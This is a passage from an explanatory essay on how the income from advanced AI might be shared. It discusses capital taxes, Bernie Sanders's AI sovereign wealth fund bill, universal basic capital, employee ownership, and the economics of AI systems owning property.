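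### Power when nobody needs workers

Even a government that accepted every claim from need might stop paying. The argument from power concerns what would make it continue:

1. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites shared wealth and political power partly because workers could strike or revolt.
2. If machines do all the work, the people who own them lose little when everyone else refuses to cooperate.
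3. People who live on government payments have no labour to withhold if the payments stop.
4. They will therefore be secure only if they also control some of the machines, or have some other power over the people who do.

Carvalho concludes that elites would have no incentive to provide a basic income. He imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow its food and run its household. Since the family no longer needs to buy or sell anything, the government has little to tax. People could still protest, but he cites evidence that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these systems reduced it.

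In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) set out a similar argument but suggest that it may be too fatalistic. Developed countries already pay large sums to elderly, disabled and destitute people whose work is not considered valuable. Each rich taxpayer also helps to fund the courts that make the others pay their taxes.

Pensions are weaker evidence of a lasting moral commitment than they seem. Most pensioners used to work, and most workers expect to become pensioners, so workers have a selfish reason to keep the system going. Support for people who have never been able to work is better evidence, but those people live in countries where almost everyone else's labour still matters, which would not be true after full automation.

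Owning shares might not make people much safer, since a government that could cancel their payments could also cancel their shares. Trammell and Ho imagine an extreme form of control in which each citizen owns some machines and has a switch to turn them off. Using the switch would be like going on strike. They acknowledge that this could be immensely risky and offer it mainly to show what direct control would mean.

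Organising the people AI replaces is also difficult. A 2026 essay in The New Republic argues that steelworkers and mill workers could act together because they shared a workplace and an identity, whereas AI scatters displaced workers before they see themselves as a group. The essay recommends making them owners, partly because a cheque cannot replace the identity that came with a job. But ownership alone would not bring them together, because millions of small shareholders can be just as scattered as the unemployed.

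If the state held the shares for everyone, it could vote on their behalf, but this might concentrate power in the government. Somin warns people not to give a government powers they would fear in their opponents' hands. People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, replies that the Trump administration shut down Anthropic's Fable model without owning any of the company. That shows how much power a government already has, but not that giving it votes on company boards as well would be harmless.

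Furendal considers the danger of concentrated power the most compelling reason for collective ownership of AI. This reason would apply to the inherited company even if its founders were still alive and had earned all their wealth, but its strength would depend on the company's size. If the company were one of 10,000 similar companies with different owners, its shareholders would have little power over anyone. If it produced most of the country's food and electricity, their control would be dangerous however fairly they had acquired it.

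### People in countries that own no AI companies

Most arguments for sharing the income from AI apply to more people than the policies they inspire would cover. Jacobin (2026), a socialist magazine, calls AI "a product of humanity" because companies train models on creative work from around the world. By that reasoning, a novelist in Nigeria has as good a claim as one in Ohio. Sanders likewise writes that the wealth must benefit humanity, but the fund he proposes would pay Americans.

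If the fund were worth $7 trillion, the figure in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, and paid out 5 per cent a year, each American would receive about $1,000 a year. Sharing the same payout among everyone in the world would reduce that to about $42 each.

Americans could reply that their taxes paid for some of the research and that they live beside the data centres. These are reasons to give them something extra, but not everything. The claim from need favours poorer countries, where $42 would buy more and full automation could remove the usual route out of poverty. A government may owe more to its own citizens than to foreigners, but that does not cancel a debt to foreigners whose work its companies wrongly copied.

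Compensation for lost jobs is especially difficult. If an American company's AI replaces a call-centre worker in Manila, the company's shareholders gain and the Philippines has to support the worker. The Philippine government may be unable to tax much of the gain. Carvalho explains that an AI company can keep its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its local subsidiaries for using it. If a subsidiary with £100 million in revenue and no other costs pays £90 million in these charges, a 25 per cent profit tax raises £2.5 million instead of £25 million.

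The argument from power also applies differently outside the United States. Carvalho expects developing countries to have little bargaining power unless they control something scarce, such as rare minerals. He warns that US companies could withhold AI from other countries, which would stop automated work there much as a national strike would.

Shares would give people abroad a claim that their own government would not have to enforce through taxes. Trammell and Ho point out that shareholders receive their dividends wherever a company moves. If the pension fund that owns 40 per cent of the inherited company were in Kenya, its members would have a lawful claim to 40 per cent of any dividends, even if every machine were in Texas. But most people in poor countries have little money to buy shares, and those who bought them would still depend on American courts to protect their property.

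## Ways to spread ownership and income

Suppose a robot factory makes £1 million in profit a year in a town of 100 people, none of whom own any of it. The council could take half the profit in tax and give each resident £5,000. It could instead take half the shares and pass on the dividends, or give each resident 0.5 per cent of the shares. If the factory pays out all its profit, every resident gets £5,000 a year in each case. But the choice affects who has a say in running the factory and how easily a later council could stop the payments.

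The main proposals for sharing income from AI differ in the same ways.

| Scheme | Who holds the asset | Who controls it | Who pays | What each person gets | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax with cash payments | Private owners | Private owners | Owners, every year | Cash | A new budget cuts the tax or the payments |
| Public wealth fund | The state | The fund's managers | Companies, donors or taxpayers | Cash or public services | Politicians divert the money or sell the shares |
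| Universal basic capital | Each citizen | Citizens or account managers | Taxpayers or companies | Assets and the income from them | People sell, or the state stops new grants |
| Employee ownership | A firm's workers | Workers or their trustees | The firm, or workers out of their pay | Shares or a bonus | Workers sell or lose their jobs |
| Subsistence income | Any owner, human or machine | The owner | Owners | Enough to live on | Payments stop |
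| Property reserved for people | People only | People | Machines, as tenants | Rent | The law lets machines buy |

### Taxing capital that can move

Trammell and Patel's main proposal is a global tax on capital, at rates that rise with wealth. If large fortunes grow by 10 per cent a year and small ones by 3 per cent, the tax rate that stops the gap from widening is given by:

1.10 × (1 − tax rate) = 1.03

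It comes to about 6.4 per cent of each large fortune a year. Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital would harm growth more than it does today, because an economy that grows by adding machines slows down when people save less.

The bigger difficulty is that owners can invest elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves existing machines where they are but builds all new ones in the other country. The low-tax country ends up with twice as much capital in around a decade if capital earns 5 per cent a year, or in a year at most if it earns 100 per cent. Robot factories would also need no skilled workers nearby, and some might operate at sea or in space, where no government could tax them.

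This is why Trammell and Patel want the tax to be global. Governments can sometimes force tax havens to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But a haven that attracted enough robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel's remaining hope, which they call tenuous, is that AI will help governments monitor each other and keep their promises.

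They also recommend taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps with a grant to every baby. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing it should do less to discourage saving than taxing people while they are alive.

Land and minerals can't move abroad to escape a tax, but the tax can't raise more than they earn, which is about 5 per cent of world income. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the United States, 5 per cent is $1.5 trillion, or about $4,400 a person each year. That could still pay for a modest basic income, though it wouldn't stop the owners of robots from getting ever richer.

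A government could also tax the use of AI. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on each use of a model, collected at the point of sale. If the tax depended on where the customer was, a company could not avoid it by moving its computers.

### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June 2026. The text of the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* sets out how it would work:

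1. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from large AI models, AI data centres, the computing hardware behind them or advanced robots. They would have 90 days to separate this business from everything else they do.
2. Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and receive nothing for them.
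3. A commission of seven people would vote with the shares and appoint as many directors as the shares allowed.
4. Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, on payments to the public or on services such as health care and housing.

Bernie Sanders's Senate office values the fund at $7 trillion and promises more than $1,000 each. With a population of about 342 million, the sums are right:

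5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 342 million = $1,023

But Congress would have to approve the spending before anyone was paid, and could put all of it into housing instead. The fund would also need the cash. The bill does not require it to sell shares, so the money could come from dividends. For the fund's half to reach $350 billion, though, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, and several of them have no profits to distribute. If the fund instead sold 5 per cent of its remaining shares every year, its stake would fall from 50 per cent to about 18 per cent in 20 years, and it would lose most of its votes.

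The fund's value would also change with the stock market. Under the bill, the payment would be based on the average of the fund's month-end values, so it would depend on when prices fall as well as how far.

| Share prices | Average value of the fund | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 |
| Halve midway through the year | $5.25 trillion | $262.5 billion | $768 |
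| At half their old level all year | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $512 |

In November 2026, International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026) reported a $6 trillion selloff that left pension funds checking how exposed they were to AI. If all those losses had been at companies covered by the bill, a $7 trillion fund would have lost $3 trillion, and the yearly payment would have dropped to about $585.

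Sanders's office replies that the companies, not the government, will bear the losses if their value falls. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but a family that had come to rely on $4,000 a year would still have to manage on less.

### Why oil money is different

Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as models, but their funds work very differently from his.

| | Norway | Alaska | Sanders's fund |
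|---|---|---|---|
| Where the money comes from | Oil and gas revenue | Oil and mineral revenue | Shares taken as a tax |
| What the fund holds | Mainly small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, and bonds | A mixture of shares, bonds, property and private investments | Half of each large AI company |
| Yearly spending | About 3% of the fund, over time | Up to 5% of a five-year average | 5% of a one-year average |
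| Where it goes | The state budget | The state budget and a dividend for residents | Payments or services, as Congress decides |

An oil state starts with one risky asset and gradually exchanges it for many others. If the price of oil collapses, Norway still has its shares in foreign food, drug and software companies. Sanders's fund would start with one industry and could diversify only by selling the shares that gave it influence. (Norway does have something closer to his plan, since the state owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, but it holds those shares outside the fund.)

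Oil is also still there if investors get scared, but an AI company's value depends heavily on researchers who can leave and investors who keep paying for new computers. Taking half of the company can therefore change its value.

Schena (2026) describes a sovereign wealth fund as a way to invest a state's surplus revenue. The United States has no surplus, and Zuckerman (2026) points out in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that a government in deficit would have to borrow to build up a fund. The government can avoid this borrowing by taking shares in companies, but any money it pays to citizens could have reduced the debt instead.

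Alaska makes its fund's payments steadier by averaging the fund's value over five years. If Sanders's fund did the same, a single year at half the old prices would cut the payment to about $920 instead of $512. But no formula can stop politicians from cutting a dividend. According to the bill's findings, Alaskans received $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, although the fund had grown in the meantime. Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the Alaskan fund at more than $89 billion. Five per cent of that is about $6,000 for each of the state's 740,000 or so residents, but most of what the fund pays out now goes to the state government.

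### Where the bill stands, and what the polls show

The U.S. Senate lists the bill as S. 4825. In June, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, but the bill lapses when the present Congress ends. Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it.

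The polling firm Verasight (2026) surveyed 1,690 American adults between 18 and 29 June and found that 69 per cent supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 2026). Support was 64 per cent when the question named Sanders as a backer (InvestmentNews, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*, 2026). Even then, 48 per cent of Republicans were in favour. Among people aged 18 to 29, support reached 81 per cent.

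A poll like this is good evidence that people want a share of the gains. But mentioning one politician moved the result by five points, so the poll is weaker evidence that they would accept a particular bill after months of argument about pensions and investment.

### What the companies and the president have offered

The AI companies have made milder proposals. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests a Public Wealth Fund, one of several ideas the company calls "early and exploratory". Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the company's aim of giving every citizen a stake, including people with no investments. The fund would hold a range of assets and could pay the returns directly to citizens.

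Companies would donate the first shares. Fortune (2026) reported that the government would probably need permission from Congress to hold them. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting a 5 per cent stake in each leading AI company.

That is far less generous than Sanders's plan. Private investors then valued OpenAI at about $850 billion, so its 5 per cent was worth $42.5 billion. A fund that paid out 5 per cent of this each year would give every American about $6. If all the companies in Sanders's $7 trillion estimate gave 5 per cent, the annual payment would be about $100.

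In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to match the policy to the severity of job losses. While losses are limited, he recommends wage insurance and incentives for employers to keep staff. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would consider a basic income funded by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains. He also mentions universal capital accounts.

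A page that Anthropic published under the same title fits policies to three levels of unemployment:

- At about 5 per cent, more people would qualify for existing investment accounts, which could hold stakes in AI companies as well as index funds.
- At about 10 per cent, the priority would be larger unemployment benefits.
- At unprecedented levels, the government might need a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or some other way of sharing equity.

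Sanders's bill overstates Anthropic's position by saying the company proposed a sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) included such funds in a collection of other people's ideas, which the company did not necessarily endorse, and the 2026 framework lists them only as a possibility for an extreme case.

Trump has sounded enthusiastic but has not committed to a plan. On 5 June he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take a stake, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Five days later he told reporters, "We're talking about giving back something to the public", and predicted that the public would become "very rich", as Fortune (2026) reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reported that the talks with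 OpenAI had gone on for more than a year without producing any terms.

There was still no fund by late October. Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* noted that some public pension plans would profit from Anthropic's stock market listing long before any of these proposals took effect. For now, the Americans with a public stake in AI are mostly teachers, police officers and other members of those plans.

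### Giving people the assets themselves

Sanders's fund would be worth about $20,000 for each American. Under universal basic capital, each person would own that $20,000. SFist (2026) describes the idea as giving residents a stake in assets such as stocks, bonds or public wealth funds.

Personal accounts are harder for a government to take back than yearly payments, because the owners can see what they would lose. But people can also lose them more easily, since someone who sells their shares to pay off a debt has no dividends the next year and, after full automation, could not earn the money back. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital. However, an account that its owner can never draw down is much like a share in a public fund.

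California is often cited as the first state to take up the idea. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on AI and jobs on 21 May 2026, Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026) announced that the state would explore "universal basic capital concepts". The phrase does not appear in the State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026). The order tells state agencies to do three things that come close to it:

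- review severance pay for displaced workers, including payment in stock
- look for ways to support companies that their employees own
- recommend ways to steer AI towards the public good, which could include spending part of AI companies' revenue on it

The deadlines for the first and third were 17 November and 15 October 2026. The order gives nobody shares and expressly creates no enforceable rights. But California already has a small scheme of this kind, CalKIDS, which the order mentions. It invests up to $1,500 for each child. At 5 per cent a year, $1,500 would grow to about $3,600 by the time the child is 18, enough for an income of $180 a year.

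Altman has another version, which he calls "universal basic compute". Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) explains that people would get access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed sum. Someone with a business idea could do a lot with this. But if computing kept getting cheaper, as Korinek expects, people who sold a fixed allowance of it would get less and less money, while their rent and food might not get cheaper.

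In *Ownership When AI Robots Do More of the Work*, the economist Richard Freeman argues that if the owners of the robots rule the world, society should spread that ownership among many more people. Workers could own shares in their employer or receive bonuses that rise with its profits.

Suppose 100 people own the warehouse where they work and divide a profit of £1 million a year, or £10,000 each. They then buy robots that raise the profit to £3 million and leave work for only ten people. If shares belong only to current staff, those ten get £300,000 each and the other 90 get nothing. If people keep their shares when they leave, all 100 get £30,000. So employee ownership can protect people from automation, but only if they keep their shares after losing their jobs. California's idea of paying severance in stock is attractive for this reason.

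Employee ownership does nothing for people who never had a job, or whose employer went bankrupt because another firm's robots were better. It also makes workers' wages and savings depend on the same company. Freeman recognises that owning shares in one's own firm is not enough, and would add pension funds, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds to spread ownership across business as a whole.

### Objections to the state as a shareholder

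Critics quoted by Columbia Gorge News expect Sanders's bill to put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill would usually still treat an AI company as American if it moved its headquarters overseas through a merger but kept mostly the same shareholders. Founders could still start their next company in another country, where the US government would find it hard to make them issue shares.

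Defenders also argue that a tax paid in shares has an advantage over one paid in cash, because it leaves the company all its money to spend on research. The LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, points out that a share tax can also raise revenue, reduce inequality and give the public some control.

The harm to investment comes later, from a less noticed part of the bill. Sanders calls the tax one-time, but whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the Treasury the same number for nothing. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it in private hands, and sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre. If the data centre is worth exactly what it cost, the company is now worth $110 billion:

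| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | $50 billion | $55 billion |
| Existing private owners | $50 billion | $45 billion |
| New investors | – | $10 billion |

Existing owners lose $5 billion on an investment that breaks even. They gain only if the data centre is worth more than $20 billion, twice its cost. The company could avoid the problem by borrowing or spending its own profits, since the Treasury would then bear half the cost. But young companies that grow by selling shares can't easily do either. Sanders could largely remove this objection by having the fund pay for its half of any new issue.

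Some governments already buy shares in AI companies. In November 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* announced that the UK's Sovereign AI fund had joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, a chip designer. Buying shares encourages investment, but taxpayers lose their money if the company fails.

Public ownership of AI companies also conflicts with regulating them. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects that it ties the public interest to company profits, though the piece does not reject taking stock altogether. Suppose that delaying an unsafe model would cut AI share prices by 10 per cent. The fund would lose $700 billion and each American's yearly payment would fall by about $100, which would give politicians a reason to oppose the delay.

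Sanders replies by giving the fund goals other than profit. Its directors could put worker welfare, public safety, competition or the environment ahead of the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for it. The fund would then protect the public better but earn less, so the government could not count on both strict control and $1,000 a person. A weaker form of the conflict already exists, because the government taxes company profits.

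Critics also worry about bailouts. The Decoder compares a government with large AI holdings to the governments that rescued banks in 2008. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company. But Congress could fund a rescue with other money, and millions of voters with a payment at stake might want it to.

The bill has several safeguards against political control. No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, they would serve five-year terms, and a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They would have to publish their votes every quarter. Still, the president would choose all seven from lists drawn up by Senate and House leaders, so one party could choose every name if it held all three offices. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes a safer alternative,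 in which governments hold small stakes without votes, but this would give up the public control that Sanders wants.

The last common objection is that the public would depend on one industry. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* argues that Americans would own a "profitable, but toxic, asset", whose success would take away jobs and burn fossil fuels. But people who fear losing their jobs to AI should want an asset that does well when AI does. The fund should pay more if AI replaces workers, and if AI disappoints, the fund will lose value but most people will still have their wages.

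But AI could succeed without enriching the companies that develop it. Trammell and Patel note that railways brought most of their gains to people who bought and sold the goods they carried, and little to those who built them. Robots could likewise replace millions of workers while competition kept AI companies' profits low. A fund with shares across the whole economy, which is closer to what OpenAI and Freeman suggest, would be better insurance.

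### If AI systems owned assets

Most of these schemes assume that people or governments own the machines. Employee ownership would fare worst if AI systems could own property, because a company staffed by AI would have no human employees to give shares to.

Universal basic capital could give everyone a good start, but if AI systems saved more than people did, they would gradually buy people's shares. Even if the government forbade sales to AI systems, they could still build up new companies of their own. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay expects something like this, arguing that the human share will fall to roughly zero because AI systems will know more about new kinds of capital than people do.

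A public fund would be less likely to be sold off, and Sanders's fund would also take half of each new company that grew large enough. But his bill taxes only corporations and partnerships. An AI system that owned data centres in its own name would be neither, so Congress would have to rewrite the bill's definition to tax it.

A tax on capital works the same way whoever the owner is, as long as the government can find the property and collect the tax. In the earlier example, machines' wealth grew by 10 per cent a year and everyone else's by 3 per cent. With a 2 per cent tax, the machines would still own a growing share of the economy, but the tax revenue would grow with their wealth, by nearly 8 per cent a year.

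A tax on AI services would raise nothing when an AI system used its own computers for its own purposes, since there would be no sale to tax. In work described in Anthropic's 2025 post, Korinek and Lockwood therefore suggest taxing AI services while people are the main consumers, then switching to taxes on computing hardware if AI systems become major consumers. They accept that a hardware tax would distort investment, but it might be the only way left to collect part of the gains.

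Korinek's 2018 slides propose two alternative schemes for an economy that people share with machines. One is a subsistence income for everyone, and the other is a "human reservation", meaning property rights that only people can hold. He also suggests steering technological progress. The earlier absorption frontier example shows how the two schemes differ. With 100 people and 400 machines, output was 500 units a year, and landowners received half of it. People earned only 10 units from work and needed 100 to live.

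Under a subsistence income, the machines could own all the land but would have to hand over 90 of their 250 units of rent. Under a human reservation, people would own the land and keep the rent. The machines would have to live on their wages, which at this point cover only 60 per cent of what they need, so their number would fall.

| | Machines | Output | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence income | 400 | 500 | 1.0 |
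| Human reservation | 133 | 300 | 1.7 |

Reserving land for people makes the economy smaller but leaves them better off. It also gives them bargaining power, because the machines need the land. A subsistence income could become cheaper to provide as technology improved, but people would depend entirely on someone continuing to pay it.

However, a reservation would be easier to evade. A machine could pay a person to own land in name only, or sign a 999-year lease at a token rent. The law would have to limit such deals and identify who really benefited from each property, much as tax authorities now try to do with shell companies.
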